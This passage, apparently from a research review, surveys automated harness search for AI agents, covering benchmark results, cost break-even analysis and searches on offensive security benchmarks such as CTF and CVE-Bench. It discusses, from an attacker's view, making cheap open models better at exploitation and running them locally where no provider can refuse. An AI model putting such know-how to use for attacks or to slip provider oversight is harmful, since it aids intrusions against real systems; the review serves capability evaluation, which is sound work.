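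Most of the gain came from the legal task, where accuracy rose from 29% to 45%. On the chemistry task, the new harness did slightly worse than ACE, scoring 14% against ACE's 16%. On nine other datasets not used in the search, it averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for ACE. The new harness lists all the possible labels, shows the most relevant past example of each, and then shows pairs of very similar cases that have different labels.

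*Meta-Harness* repeated the search with less information to find out which part of the record matters. The table also includes a search with no history, where the meta-agent made independent attempts from the same starting point. All the scores come from the search set, so they aren't comparable with the held-out score of 48.6%.

| What the meta-agent could read | Median candidate | Best candidate |
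|---|---|---|
| No history | 34.0 | 44.2 |
| Code and scores | 34.6 | 41.3 |
| Code, scores and written summaries | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| Code, scores and full traces | 50.0 | 56.7 |

Giving the meta-agent a history of code and scores worked no better than giving it no history, which matches what El and colleagues found for ADAS. Adding summaries didn't help, but adding full traces helped so much that the median candidate beat the best candidate from every other version. The meta-agent can learn from a score that a harness failed, but it needs the trace to find out why.

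An automated search on olympiad maths gave a smaller gain. It tried 109 methods for the harness to look up similar problems in a collection of more than 500,000 solved ones. On 200 new problems, the best method raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which the search had never used. But a standard keyword search of the same collection, which is easy to set up, raised it by 3.4 points.

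### TerminalBench-2

Meta-Harness faced its hardest competition on TerminalBench-2, a benchmark of 89 long tasks that an agent must complete at a command line without help. Several teams had been improving their harnesses for this benchmark by hand and publishing the results. Meta-Harness started from two of the openly available harnesses, Terminus 2 and Terminus-KIRA. The table shows the percentage of tasks each harness completed with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and its smaller model, Haiku 4.5. People built every harness in the table except Meta-Harness's.

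| Harness | Opus 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| ForgeCode | 81.8 | – |
| **Meta-Harness** | **76.4** | **37.6** |
| Capy | 75.3 | – |
| Terminus-KIRA | 74.7 | 33.7 |
| MAYA-V2 | 72.1 | – |
| TongAgents | 71.9 | – |
| Droid | 69.9 | – |
| Mux | 66.5 | – |
| Terminus 2 | 62.9 | 28.3 |
| Claude Code | 58.0 | 27.5 |
| Goose | – | 35.5 |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | – | 29.8 |
| OpenHands | – | 13.9 |

With Haiku 4.5, the automatic search produced the best harness on the list, 2.1 points ahead of Goose. With Opus 4.6, its harness came second. It beat Terminus-KIRA, one of the search's starting points, by 1.7 points, or about one and a half tasks, but scored 5.4 points below ForgeCode. *Meta-Harness* reports a failed attempt to reproduce that top score from ForgeCode's public code.

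The winning change added about 80 lines to Terminus-KIRA. Before the model's first turn, the harness runs one command that lists the working folder, the programming languages and installers on the machine, and the available memory, and puts the result in the prompt. Without this, agents typically spend their first two to four turns finding it out. The new harness did better than Terminus-KIRA on seven of the 89 tasks, and most of those seven needed specialised software that might not have been installed.

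The search's first six candidates all scored below the starting harness. The first two fixed different bugs, but both also rewrote the prompt to tell the agent to clean up after itself. In the third round, the meta-agent worked out from the traces that agents following this prompt were deleting files the tasks needed. It restored the old prompt and kept the bug fixes, and the new candidate scored only 1.1 points below the starting harness, instead of about six. The next three candidates changed the code that decides when a task is finished, the wording of the prompt, and how long the agent waits for output. When these also scored lower than the starting harness, the meta-agent concluded that changing existing parts was risky, and in the seventh round it tried adding information instead.

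These scores call for some caution because the search chose its harness on the same 89 tasks that produced the final score. *Meta-Harness* defends this by arguing that the benchmark is too small and expensive to split, and that people who tune harnesses by hand also work on the full set. The researchers searched the code for text copied from particular tasks. That check can catch memorised answers, but it can't show whether the winning harness was partly lucky, and luck could explain a lead of one or two tasks.

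The differences among the hand-built harnesses are much larger, with scores ranging from 58.0% to 81.8% with Opus 4.6 and from 13.9% to 35.5% with Haiku 4.5. An evaluator who tested Opus 4.6 in Claude Code would report 58.0%, which is 18.4 points below what an attacker could get with the Meta-Harness result. Switching to Terminus-KIRA, which is free to download, would cut that gap to 1.7 points without any search. On this benchmark, an evaluator therefore loses far more by picking an arbitrary harness than by failing to improve on the best public one.

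This may not hold for every safety test. TerminalBench-2 has good public harnesses because many teams competed on it, in effect searching by hand. A government's private set of dangerous tasks has no public leaderboard, so the best available harness might be a general-purpose one that nobody has tuned for that kind of work. An automatic search would then have more room to improve on it.

### Later methods and the problem of new tasks

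In later work from 2026, researchers paid more attention to whether the improvements hold on new tasks. Agentic Harness Engineering divides the harness into separately editable parts, such as tools, memory and the main prompt, and, according to Zhao and colleagues, ties each change to a prediction of its effect. In *Harness Compass*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this method on SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software bugs, using 50 tasks for the search and setting aside 450. Both methods they compared started from a bare harness whose only tool was a command line, and all the agents ran on GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning switched off.

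After 20 rounds, Agentic Harness Engineering raised the score on the tasks used in the search from 54.0% to 63.0%. On the 450 held-out tasks, the score rose from 51.6% to 54.7%, only about a third of that gain.

HarnessCompass, the paper's own method, changes three things to prevent this:

- It rejects any edit that mentions a particular task, test or piece of the code under repair. Every new instruction has to include a condition for when it applies, which the agent can check on a task it has never seen.
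- It asks the agent that did the work what got in its way. After a failed run, the agent reports on the harness once before learning the result and once after. HarnessCompass keeps a complaint only if the trace supports it.
- It edits the executable parts of the harness and the written guidance separately, producing two versions in each round. It then takes the better version and adds whatever is useful and compatible from the other.

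Zhang, Zhou and colleagues added these changes one at a time. Each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Harness | Search tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Bare starting harness | 54.0 | 51.6 |
| With the ban on task-specific edits | 62.0 | 58.4 |
| With the agent's own reports | 66.0 | 55.8 |
| With separate editing and merging | 66.0 | 60.4 |

Most of the improvement came from the ban on task-specific edits. The agent's reports looked helpful on the search tasks, where they raised the score by four points, but they lowered it by 2.6 points on new tasks. The full method beat Agentic Harness Engineering by 5.7 points on the held-out tasks. It also needed only five rounds, but it saves less computation than that suggests because each round runs the tasks three times, once with the current harness and once with each of the two new versions.

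The finished harness also helped a model from another company, raising Claude Sonnet 4.6's held-out score from 70.2% to 73.6% without further search. An attacker who searches in advance would want this kind of general improvement, but the ban on task-specific edits could be dropped if the attacker searches on the target itself.

These results provide little evidence about how automated design compares with skilled human engineers, because the comparison includes no strong hand-built harness. Beating a bare command line by nine points is a much easier test than the one used for Meta-Harness on TerminalBench-2.

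Another weakness is that a meta-agent free to change anything mostly rewrites instructions, as the experiments with permissions showed. RobustSGPO, the method that Zhao and colleagues tested on a company's brainstorming agents, addresses this by choosing the type of edit and the agents it will affect before the meta-agent writes anything. It rejects any patch that makes other changes. When the edit adds or removes an agent, fixed code changes the files, and the meta-agent writes only the instructions for any new agent. RobustSGPO also keeps the best version from each type of edit, even if it is worse than the current best version overall, and sometimes builds on it later.

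Zhao and colleagues added these controls one at a time and counted how many of 30 held-out tasks the agents completed. Agents from the original search, which left the choice of edit to the model, completed 18. Choosing the edit in advance raised this to 19, and rejecting patches that strayed from it raised it to 20. Letting fixed code add and remove agents produced the largest gain, to 23, mainly from tasks where one agent has to hand work to another. Before that control, fewer than half of the attempts to add or remove an agent produced a valid harness; afterwards, 28 of 36 did. Keeping the alternative versions raised the total to 24.

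Some of this improvement came from using more tokens in each round of the full method. When both searches were limited to 20 million tokens, the full method still beat the original, 4.14 to 3.77 on a five-point quality scale, but keeping alternative versions accounted for only 0.04 points of that difference. Zhao and colleagues tested a single workflow and did not compare RobustSGPO with Meta-Harness or any other competing method, so its ranking among them is unknown.

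## Can search make a cheap model perform like an expensive one?

Search can also be used to save money, by finding a harness in which a cheap model performs about as well as an expensive one. This can work very well on repetitive tasks. In the main study of the question, a small open model came within ten points of a frontier model on average, at about 4% of the run cost. Whether the search pays for itself depends on what the cheap agent replaces and how often it runs.

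### Seven business tasks

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, tested three small models on seven kinds of routine work: auditing attendance records, approving budget requests, sending stock alerts, finding anomalies in sensor data, writing tests for websites, administering an online shop, and restructuring code. Most had 100 instances, and the researchers held out 60% of the instances for the final test. The small models were Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3 Coder 30B and Ministral 3 8B, all with public weights. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was both the expensive model to match and the meta-agent that designed the small models' harnesses.

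The search picks harnesses to revise, and tests each revision, much as GEPA does. Gemini reads the full traces of a batch of runs, the harness's code, and a record of earlier edits and their effects. It can change the prompt, the tools, the handling of memory, or small scripts that run before or after a tool call. Each search had a total budget of $20, including Gemini's analysis and all the test runs. Yang and colleagues ran three searches for each of the 21 pairs of task and model and kept the harness with the best validation score, so the whole experiment cost $1,260.

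In the budget task, an agent collects equipment requests, looks up prices and policies, and replies to managers. Gemma scored 75.0% in the generic harness, where it had to make its own plan and choose from a large set of tools. After 23 rounds, the search produced a harness with a fixed step-by-step plan, fewer tools, and a script that stops the agent from sending anyone the same message twice. Gemma then scored 98.3%, slightly above Gemini's 97.3%, and the cost per run fell by more than half because the agent no longer repeated the same steps.

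The table shows held-out accuracy and average cost per run for Gemma (the best small model) and for Gemini in the generic harness.

| Task | Gemma, generic harness | Gemma, searched harness | Gemini | Run cost, searched Gemma | Run cost, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance | 91.7 | 95.7 | 96.5 | $0.027 | $0.894 |
| Budgets | 75.0 | 98.3 | 97.3 | $0.017 | $0.219 |
| Stock alerts | 5.0 | 58.9 | 86.7 | $0.089 | $5.785 |
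| Anomalies | 5.0 | 99.4 | 98.9 | $0.033 | $1.450 |
| Website tests | 9.9 | 98.1 | 85.7 | $0.021 | $0.667 |
| Online shop | 1.1 | 45.6 | 76.7 | $0.165 | $2.011 |
| Restructuring code | 32.2 | 65.0 | 86.1 | $0.147 | $1.116 |
| **Average** | **31.4** | **80.2** | **89.7** | **$0.071** | **$1.735** |

Across all three small models, the search significantly improved 16 of the 21 model-task pairs, and seven pairs closed the gap with Gemini. Choosing a different small model for each task could improve results further. Qwen scored 96.7% on stock alerts, compared with 58.9% for Gemma. Using Qwen for that task and Gemma for the others would give an average of 85.5%.

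These gains are very large, partly because the starting point was poor. On the anomaly task, the winning harness explained the naming convention for the database's tables, replaced a tool that returned too much text, and hid all but seven of more than 40 tools. Gemma's 5% in the generic harness therefore mostly reflected a lack of information about its environment. A competent engineer might have made the same changes by hand, but the experiment included no hand-tuned harness for comparison.

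But an evaluator could make the same mistake. An evaluator who tested Gemma in the generic harness would have measured 31.4%, and three searches costing $60 per task raised that score by 48.8 points. On TerminalBench-2, the gap between Claude Code and the Meta-Harness result was 18.4 points. A low score for a small model in a general-purpose harness is therefore weak evidence that the model can't do the task.

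### Varied tasks and weak models

A harness helps most when every instance of a task needs roughly the same procedure. Yang and colleagues measured variety by comparing the sequences of tool calls that a frontier model made on different instances of a task. The more these sequences differed, the lower the small models scored after the search, with a rank correlation of −0.96 across the seven tasks. Varied tasks might just be harder, so they also built versions of the attendance and budget tasks with different numbers of distinct workflows. Accuracy after the search fell from 89.1% with the least variety to 68.0% with the most.

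Ministral, the weakest model, gained the least, with its average rising 15.5 points from 9.5% to 25.0%. Its results varied widely by task. On attendance records, its score rose from 0.2% to 63.3% while the cost of a run fell from 15 cents to a fifth of a cent. On stock alerts and anomalies, it scored zero both before and after the search. A harness can supply a plan or a missing fact, but the model still has to carry out the steps.

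Harnesses also didn't transfer cleanly from one small model to another. Ministral had trouble with the file-editing tools, and Qwen sometimes wrote its tool calls in the wrong format, so each needed different repairs. Yang and colleagues conclude that a developer who changes models should search again. This seems to conflict with the earlier results, where GEPA's prompts and HarnessCompass's harness helped models they weren't designed for. The likely explanation is that advice about the task carries over to other models, but repairs for one model's errors don't.

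### When does a search pay for itself?

Let S be the cost of the search, c₁ the run cost of the cheap agent it produces, and c₀ the run cost of the agent it replaces. After n uses, the cheap agent has cost S + n·c₁ in total and the other would have cost n·c₀. The two are equal when

n = S / (c₀ − c₁),

which is the search cost divided by the saving per use. With the averages for Gemma and Gemini, one $20 search gives 20 / (1.735 − 0.071), or about 12.02, so it pays for itself on the 13th run. Yang and colleagues report the same figure, averaged across tasks and models. But they kept the best of three searches, so a fairer search cost is $60, which takes 37 runs to recover. The number varies with the price of the task: about 11 runs for stock alerts, where Gemini costs almost $6 a time, and about 300 for budget requests, where it costs 22 cents.

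The formula treats a run of either agent as equally valuable, although Gemma fails more often. To compare the cost per *success*, let p₁ and p₀ be the success rates of the new agent and the old one. Break-even then comes at

n = S / (c₀·p₁/p₀ − c₁).

The first term in the brackets is the cost of using the old agent to get as many successes as the new one gets per run. With success rates of 80.2% for Gemma and 89.7% for Gemini, the break-even point rises only from 37 runs to 41. If the whole expression in brackets is zero or negative, the search never pays for itself.

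El and colleagues, whose archive experiments appear in the previous section, did a break-even analysis of this second kind and got a far less favourable result. They included the cost of writing and scoring 30 designs, and calculated how many questions the best one would have to answer before its cost per correct answer fell below that of the best hand-built agent. When the meta-agent saw none of its earlier designs, the search broke even after about 15,000 questions on reading comprehension and general knowledge, but never on maths or graduate-level science. With the other two ways of choosing what the meta-agent saw, it never broke even on any subject.

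A search can raise accuracy and still lose money, as the maths result shows. The version without history raised the held-out score from 38.4% to 51.8%, a factor of 1.35. For that to be a loss no matter how many questions the new agent answers, it must have cost at least 1.35 times as much per question. The agents the searches designed generally cost more to run than the hand-built ones.

The two papers differ mainly because they use different baselines. El and colleagues compared the new agent with other uses of the same cheap model, GPT-3.5. Yang and colleagues compared a small model, Gemma, with Gemini, which cost 24 times as much per run. If we instead compare Gemma in the harness found by search with Gemma in its generic harness, the $60 spent on search takes about 1,500 uses to recover, rather than 41.

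That is only a tenth of 15,000, and the kind of task probably explains much of the remaining difference. El and colleagues' benchmarks consist of single questions, which a cheap model can answer in one call, so there is little money to save and the usual way to improve is to add calls. Business tasks take many steps, and a bad harness wastes some of them. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the search raised the average accuracy of both Qwen and Ministral while lowering their average run costs. The search methods also differed. Gemini read full traces of failed runs, which show where an agent wastes effort, while El and colleagues' meta-agent worked from code and scores.

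Neither calculation includes the work of building the search set, which required collecting practice instances of each business task (40 for most tasks) and writing a program to grade them.

### Searches that count the cost of each run

Yang and colleagues searched for better harnesses only for the small models, and Gemini might also have become cheaper if they had searched for one for it. *HarnessPro* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that tries to raise scores and cut run costs together. In each round, a model looks through traces for failures and wasted work. It then writes three plans for each current harness: one to cut costs, one to raise the score and one to balance the two. The search discards any version that scores below the original harness or that another version beats on both score and cost, and it ends with up to three harnesses with different run costs.

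On 59 held-out tasks from TerminalBench-2, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness scored 69.5% at $0.89 per task. The cheapest harness from the search scored 72.9% at $0.43, and the most accurate scored 80.8% at $0.72. The cheapest harness's 3.4-point gain amounts to two tasks, so its halved cost is the firmer result. These harnesses decide from the task description how much reasoning and how many tool calls to allow. On a standard task, one of them reminds the agent after 14 calls to avoid redundant checks, reminds it after 26 to finish and verify its work, and allows no more calls after 44. Telling the model to reason less works much worse. When Pan and colleagues did that to a harness from an earlier method, its cost fell from $1.09 to $0.45, but its score fell from 76.3% to 62.7%.

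If a search could also halve Gemini's cost per run on the business tasks, Gemma would still be much cheaper, at 8% of Gemini's cost instead of 4%. But it would take 76 runs instead of 37 to recover the cost of a $60 search.

HarnessPro also needed no answer key. A model wrote tests for each practice task from its description and a first attempt, and the search used those tests to score candidates. In a preliminary check, the tests caught 83.3% of failed runs, while a model that judged the traces directly caught 41.7%. Generating tests this way removes some of the work of building a search set, though someone still has to find the practice tasks.

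*HARBOR* (Sengupta and Wang, 2026) treats the problem as choosing which features of an existing harness to switch on. It sets a search budget, which the developer spends once, and a deployment budget, which caps the average cost of each later run. HARBOR fits a statistical model that predicts a configuration's score from which features are on, then uses it to pick the next test with the highest expected improvement per dollar. These tests often use only a small sample of tasks. The search avoids configurations that will probably score worse than the harness with all of those features off.

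Sengupta and Wang of JP Morgan first tuned a harness by hand in four rounds for GPT-5.4-nano, a very small commercial model, on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench-2. With every extra feature off, the model completed 15 tasks. With the best manual combination of features it completed 17, and with a later combination of eight features, several taken from published research, it completed 12. HARBOR's automated search found a configuration with two features that also completed 17. The search cost about as much as three and a half runs of the whole benchmark.

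Each score has a margin of error of about three tasks, so this result doesn't show that HARBOR improved the agent. Five configurations it proposed completed 16.6 tasks on average. One of the two features in its chosen configuration, a memory of earlier sessions, never retrieved anything. The search also began with the log of the manual rounds, and the figure leaves out the cost of those rounds. HARBOR did avoid the harmful features, which is useful. One of them had GPT-5.4-nano check its answers before submitting them, which mostly turned right answers into wrong ones. The same step reportedly helps a stronger model, so copying a good harness from a frontier model can make a cheap one worse. Like Yang and colleagues, Sengupta and Wang expect to need a new search whenever the tasks, the agent or the model changes.

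### Getting more from a fixed small model

Letting an agent make more calls is an easy way to raise its score, so a fair test of a search should count them. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) did this in *MLExpert* with GPT-4.1-nano, another very small model, on AIME, a US maths competition for school students. They trained a model, also called MLExpert, to run long series of machine-learning experiments, then had it and several other models each write a harness around GPT-4.1-nano. Each had four hours to write its harness, using the 30 problems from 2025. The harness could make up to ten calls per problem, and the researchers tested the finished version on the problems from 2023, 2024 and 2026.

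| Designer of the harness | Held-out accuracy | Calls per problem |
|---|---|---|
| None, one call | 20.0 | 1.00 |
| None, majority vote among five answers | 24.8 | 5.00 |
| Base model, before MLExpert's training | 23.3 | 5.74 |
| MLExpert, trained on examples only | 38.1 | 3.51 |
| Kimi K3 | 40.0 | 8.65 |
| MLExpert, fully trained | 43.7 | 8.40 |
| GLM-5.3 | 48.1 | 9.39 |

The harness from the partly trained MLExpert scored 38.1% with 3.51 calls per problem, while the five-vote majority scored 24.8%, so extra calls alone don't explain the harness's gain. Memorised answers don't explain it either. On the 2026 problems, which are newer than GPT-4.1-nano, the harness scored 36.7%, compared with 16.7% for a single call.

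By El and colleagues' measure, though, the search still made each correct answer more expensive. Calling the model once per problem takes five calls per correct answer, the 38.1% harness takes about nine, and the five-vote majority takes about twenty. Calls are only a rough guide to cost, since some are longer than others. The harness is worth using for problems that GPT-4.1-nano usually gets wrong, but single calls are cheaper for someone who just wants many correct answers and can check them.

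### What this means for an attacker

An attacker with one target has little financial reason to spend $60 searching for a cheap agent to avoid a $1.74 run. For an attacker with a thousand similar targets, at Yang and colleagues' average prices, a thousand runs of Gemini would cost $1,735, while the search and a thousand runs of Gemma would cost $131. Gemma would succeed about 800 times, compared with Gemini's 900. The saving is largest when one procedure works on every target, which is also when the search works best. The experiment with varied workflows suggests that an attacker who needs a new plan for each target would gain less.

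One run of Gemini costs as much as 24 runs of Gemma, so the attacker could spend some of the saving on repeated attempts. With a verifier, this could close much of the remaining gap if Gemma's failures are partly bad luck. The HARBOR experiments give some reason to think a small model's failures often are. No full run that Sengupta and Wang report completed more than 19 of the 89 tasks, but at least one of the configurations they tried succeeded on each of 81 tasks. Their figures don't separate the effect of changing the configuration from that of trying again, but an attacker who can recognise success doesn't need to know which one helped.

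Besides saving money, an attacker might choose a small open model because they can run it on their own hardware, where no provider can refuse a request or close an account. So it matters whether designing the cheap agent takes a strong model, and it usually seems to. When Yang and colleagues replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with a cheaper version of Gemini as the meta-agent, the search could run more rounds but produced worse harnesses. In the AIME experiment, the untrained base model's harness scored below a simple majority vote, while GLM-5.3's scored almost twice as high. *HarnessOpt-Bench* found that changing the model that designs the harness affected the result almost twice as much, on average, as changing the coding tool it worked through.

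If the designer is a commercial model, its provider could notice what the harness is for, because the traces and code pass through the provider's servers during the search. But once someone has made a harness, others can copy it without access to the designer. The designer also may not need to be a large commercial model. After special training, MLExpert, which has 35 billion parameters, not many more than Gemma, wrote a better harness than the much larger Kimi K3.

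## What happens when the search is applied to offensive security tasks?

Researchers have run these searches on security benchmarks, and small budgets have produced large gains. The first results came mostly from agents that revise their harness between attempts at the same target. In later work with stronger models, searching in advance also helped on new targets. All the agents worked on practice systems or local copies of real software, so the results don't show how well a harness found by search would do against a live, defended system.

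### Why security tasks suit search

Wei and colleagues expect search to work well in security because of the readily available verifiers described earlier and because of the financial incentives. Software companies pay for reports of flaws, and ransomware alone brings criminals an estimated billion dollars or more a year. An attacker with that much to gain can justify a large search budget.

*CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds two arguments for searching on the target itself. First, security targets differ so much that a harness tuned for one may be little use on the next, whereas programming tasks share most of their tools and routines. Second, a working attack on a single target already earns a competition point or a bug bounty, while a patch that passes its tests still needs careful review before anyone uses it.

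Failures are less informative in offensive security tasks. After a failed attempt, the target often drops the connection or returns nothing, so even the trace may not show clearly what went wrong.

### Targets that reset and targets that remember

On-target search needs a target that resets, and a live server may not. After a few failures, it can block the attacker's address, lock accounts or start logging more closely. That leaves the attacker with advance search on practice tasks and one real attempt. Wei and colleagues suggest that an attacker could make the practice more realistic by first studying the live system and building an imitation of it.

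For widely used software, the imitation can be nearly exact. Wang, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Self-Evolving Playbooks for Agentic Security Auditing*, assume an attacker who can obtain the target software and run it in isolation. Such an attacker could search on the copy until the budget runs out and try only the finished result on the live system, so allowing only one attempt does not always protect a target from on-target search. But the copy lacks the owner's settings, monitoring and staff, so an attack that works on it may fail on the live system.

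### A $36 budget

Wei and colleagues ran the first direct test in May 2025. They tested Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion parameters, in a published capture-the-flag harness with a limit of 20 steps. It solved 58% of the 36 held-out InterCode-CTF tasks on the first attempt. They then asked how much an attacker could improve that score with eight hours on an H100, a data-centre chip, for less than $36. The attacker could vary five things but could not use a stronger model or outside help.

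| What the attacker changes | What eight hours buys |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Up to 33 attempts per task |
| Step limit | 5 attempts per task at 50 steps each |
| Prompt, rewritten after each failure | Up to 15 attempts per task |
| Model weights, retrained on the agent's own successes | One round of training and up to 3 attempts |
| Workflow, searched for on practice tasks | At most three rounds of search and up to 3 attempts |

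Rewriting the prompt worked best, raising the score from a baseline of 58% to at least 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%. After each failure, the model read the trace and its own earlier revisions, then wrote a new version of the prompt that describes the task. This takes one extra model call per attempt, but it beat plain repetition with fewer than half as many attempts.

Part of the gain came from retries, because the baseline had one attempt and the improved agent had up to 15. That part doesn't apply to targets that allow only one attempt. For those targets, raising the step limit helped up to 40 steps, which took about two and a half hours of computing. Beyond that, the score stopped rising. Agents often got stuck repeating the same command, which more steps don't fix.

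The workflow search followed the ADAS method, with Qwen as its own meta-agent. It found workflows that beat the original, but scores varied widely from one candidate to the next. Wei and colleagues attribute this to a weak signal, because the meta-agent was given only earlier workflows and their scores. In the *Meta-Harness* experiments, too, a history of code and scores helped little without full traces. Each round also took about two hours, nearly all of it for testing, so the budget allowed very few rounds.

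The study shows that a search that uses little compute can help a modest model on easy tasks, but it provides little evidence about harder targets. InterCode-CTF comes from a competition for high-school students, and the published error bands cover only random variation between runs, not the choice of those 36 tasks.

### Sixteen attempts, with and without revision

Fan and colleagues ran a much larger test of on-target search in May 2026. They used four open models (DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen3 235B) and three benchmarks, which were NYU CTF (192 capture-the-flag challenges from university competitions), AutoPenBench (33 simulated break-ins) and CVE-Bench (40 tasks on web applications with publicly known vulnerabilities). The agents attempted CVE-Bench both with and without a description of the vulnerability, so there were 16 combinations of model and test.

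Every search starts from the same minimal agent. When an attempt fails, the model summarises the trace, diagnoses what went wrong and rates the agent's progress from 0 to 100. The search keeps the most promising agents and writes three revised versions of each. A revision can change four parts of the harness:

- the general strategy in the main prompt;
- the instructions for working in the environment;
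- the way the harness presents results to the model;
- a library of notes that the agent can open when it needs them.

The search ends when an attempt succeeds or after 16 attempts. For comparison, Fan and colleagues ran the minimal agent 16 times without changing it and counted a target as solved if any attempt succeeded.

The table shows three of the 16 combinations, including the largest gain over the fixed agent (AutoPenBench) and one of the two smallest (CVE-Bench). The figures are percentages of targets solved.

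| Benchmark and model | Fixed agent, 1 attempt | Fixed agent, 4 attempts | Fixed agent, 16 attempts | Best hand-built agent, 4 attempts | Revised between attempts, up to 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU CTF, Kimi K2.5 | 30.4 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 42.2 | 54.7 |
| AutoPenBench, Qwen3 235B | 13.4 | 22.9 | 24.3 | 27.3 | 63.6 |
| CVE-Bench with descriptions, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 16.9 | 24.8 | 27.5 | 20.0 | 32.5 |

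Averaged over all 16 combinations, going from 4 to 16 attempts added only 1.4 points to the fixed agent's score. Revising the harness between attempts beat the fixed agent's 16-attempt score by 13.6 points. An evaluator who saw the fixed agent level off after four attempts might well have mistaken that score for the model's limit on these benchmarks.

The gains varied widely around the average. The search gained 21.2 points on AutoPenBench and 6.9 on CVE-Bench with descriptions, where the fixed agent was also still improving with more attempts. On a benchmark of 40 tasks, a five-point gain is only two tasks, and the table has no margins of error. But the search did better in all 16 combinations, which would be very unlikely if revision made no difference.

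The search also used 17.5% fewer tokens than the fixed agent's 16 attempts. Both stopped working on a target once they solved it, and the search solved more targets. On NYU CTF, however, the search used slightly more tokens with two of the four models. The published totals don't separately list the tokens used to diagnose failures and rewrite the harness.

#### The comparison with hand-built agents

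Fan and colleagues report that the search beat the best specialised hand-built agent by 14.0 points on average. This is weaker evidence than the comparison with the fixed agent, because the hand-built agents had only 4 attempts per target, and the paper's resource figures list only three runs per target for most of them. Fan and colleagues argue that 12 more attempts would have changed little, because that many extra attempts added little for the minimal agent. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and an agent with a different design might gain more from extra attempts.

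The results are mixed when compute is measured in tokens instead of attempts. With Kimi K2.5 on NYU CTF, the best hand-built agent used less than a sixth as many tokens as the search. On CVE-Bench without descriptions, the best hand-built agent used more tokens in 4 attempts than the search did in 16. The hand-built agent scored 35.0% and the search scored 37.5%, a difference of one task.

On AutoPenBench, even the minimal agent, a simple loop with no security expertise, beat the specialised agents with three of the four models when given 4 attempts. With Kimi K2.5 it scored 60.3%, against 42.4% for the better of the two specialised agents. People wrote the specialised harnesses for earlier models, so beating them doesn't show that the search would beat a skilled team working with the same model today.

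#### Other searches on the same budget

Fan and colleagues also adapted two general methods to security tasks, one of which was ACE, the note-keeping method from the *Meta-Harness* comparison. With Kimi K2.5 and 16 attempts at each target, ACE scored 43.2% on NYU CTF, 54.5% on AutoPenBench and 27.5% on CVE-Bench without descriptions. CyberEvolver scored 54.7%, 72.7% and 37.5%. On AutoPenBench, ACE also scored lower than the fixed agent, which reached 60.6% with 16 attempts.

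The other was HGM, a method for improving coding agents. It tries to find one good harness for all targets rather than a separate one for each. Fan and colleagues gave it 640 attempts on the 40 CVE-Bench tasks, an average of 16 per task. Together, its agents solved 25.0% of the tasks, compared with 20.0% for the fixed agent. CyberEvolver solved 37.5% with the same budget as HGM, so results can depend heavily on the search method. Of the 69 new versions that HGM produced, 50 added or edited tools, and many of those tools only repackaged commands the agent could already run.

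Dividing the harness into four parts seems to matter most in CyberEvolver. When Fan and colleagues removed that division, the score fell from 37.5% to 27.5%. It fell to 30.0% when they followed a single line of revisions instead of several competing ones, and to 32.5% when they removed the structured diagnosis. These drops equal four, three and two tasks, so the order of importance is uncertain.

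#### Faulty checks and remembered answers

On-target search needs a verifier, and a faulty one can mislead it. An early version of CVE-Bench counted some failed attempts as successes. By one estimate, the best single-attempt score on the affected tasks fell from about 29% to about 7% after a correction. Fan and colleagues used a corrected version and fixed another fault, which could count an application's own start-up activity as a success. A search is more exposed to such faults than a single run because it keeps trying until something passes.

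Agents may also have memorised answers to public challenges. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) cites a comparison of old challenges with live competitions that found 71 cases where agents recalled a flag from training data instead of solving the task. Fan and colleagues looked for flags submitted without supporting work and found that successful agents generally spent several steps investigating the target first. Memorisation would also have helped the fixed agent in its 16 attempts, so it probably doesn't explain much of the gap.

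### Advance search with stronger models

Search might improve stronger models less. Fan and colleagues note that OpenAI reported 90% for GPT-5.3-Codex on an older version of CVE-Bench without descriptions, while their own best agent scored 37.5% in that setting. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI used 34 of the 40 tasks and the older grader, but the gap is large enough to raise doubts about whether gains on open models carry over to frontier models.

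In *SelfOp*, Ullah, Kaya and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4, which they treat as a frontier model, and the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini. They used the CyberGym benchmark, in which an agent receives a description of a known flaw in open-source software and must produce an input that triggers it. They used 224 tasks for the search and 80 for the final test, with one attempt at each. Because the search was done in advance, the results are relevant to attackers who can't retry.

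The agents ran in OpenAI's Codex. The search edited only a "skill", a file of instructions with reference documents that the agent opens when needed, and not Codex's code. After each batch of 16 tasks, the model analysed every run, grouped the lessons and dropped those that too few tasks supported. It then checked whether the skill already covered each remaining lesson, so it could strengthen an existing instruction instead of adding another. Each model wrote its own skill, and Ullah and colleagues then swapped the skills between models.

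| Model | Original instructions | Skill it wrote itself | Skill the other model wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 38 | 55 | 65 |
| GPT-5.4 | 49 | 67.5 | 62 |

The stronger model gained slightly more than the weaker one, 18.5 points compared with 17. GPT-5.4-mini also did better with GPT-5.4's skill than with its own, and came within 2.5 points of GPT-5.4 at its best, although GPT-5.4 costs 3.5 times as much per token. This resembles the business tasks in the previous section, where a strong model designed harnesses for cheap ones.

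The search was affordable. Scoring the skill on the 80 test tasks after each of the 14 steps cost $1,400, or about $1.25 a run. At that price, the 128 practice runs that produced GPT-5.4-mini's chosen skill would have cost about $160, not counting the analysis.

The search was also easy to get wrong. When Ullah and colleagues doubled the batch size to 32 tasks, GPT-5.4-mini scored 35%, below its starting point of 38%. It also scored 35% when they required more agreement between tasks before accepting a lesson. A simpler search, in which the model read a whole batch and proposed changes in one pass, reached 41%. An attacker who didn't know the right settings could have paid for a search that made the agent worse.

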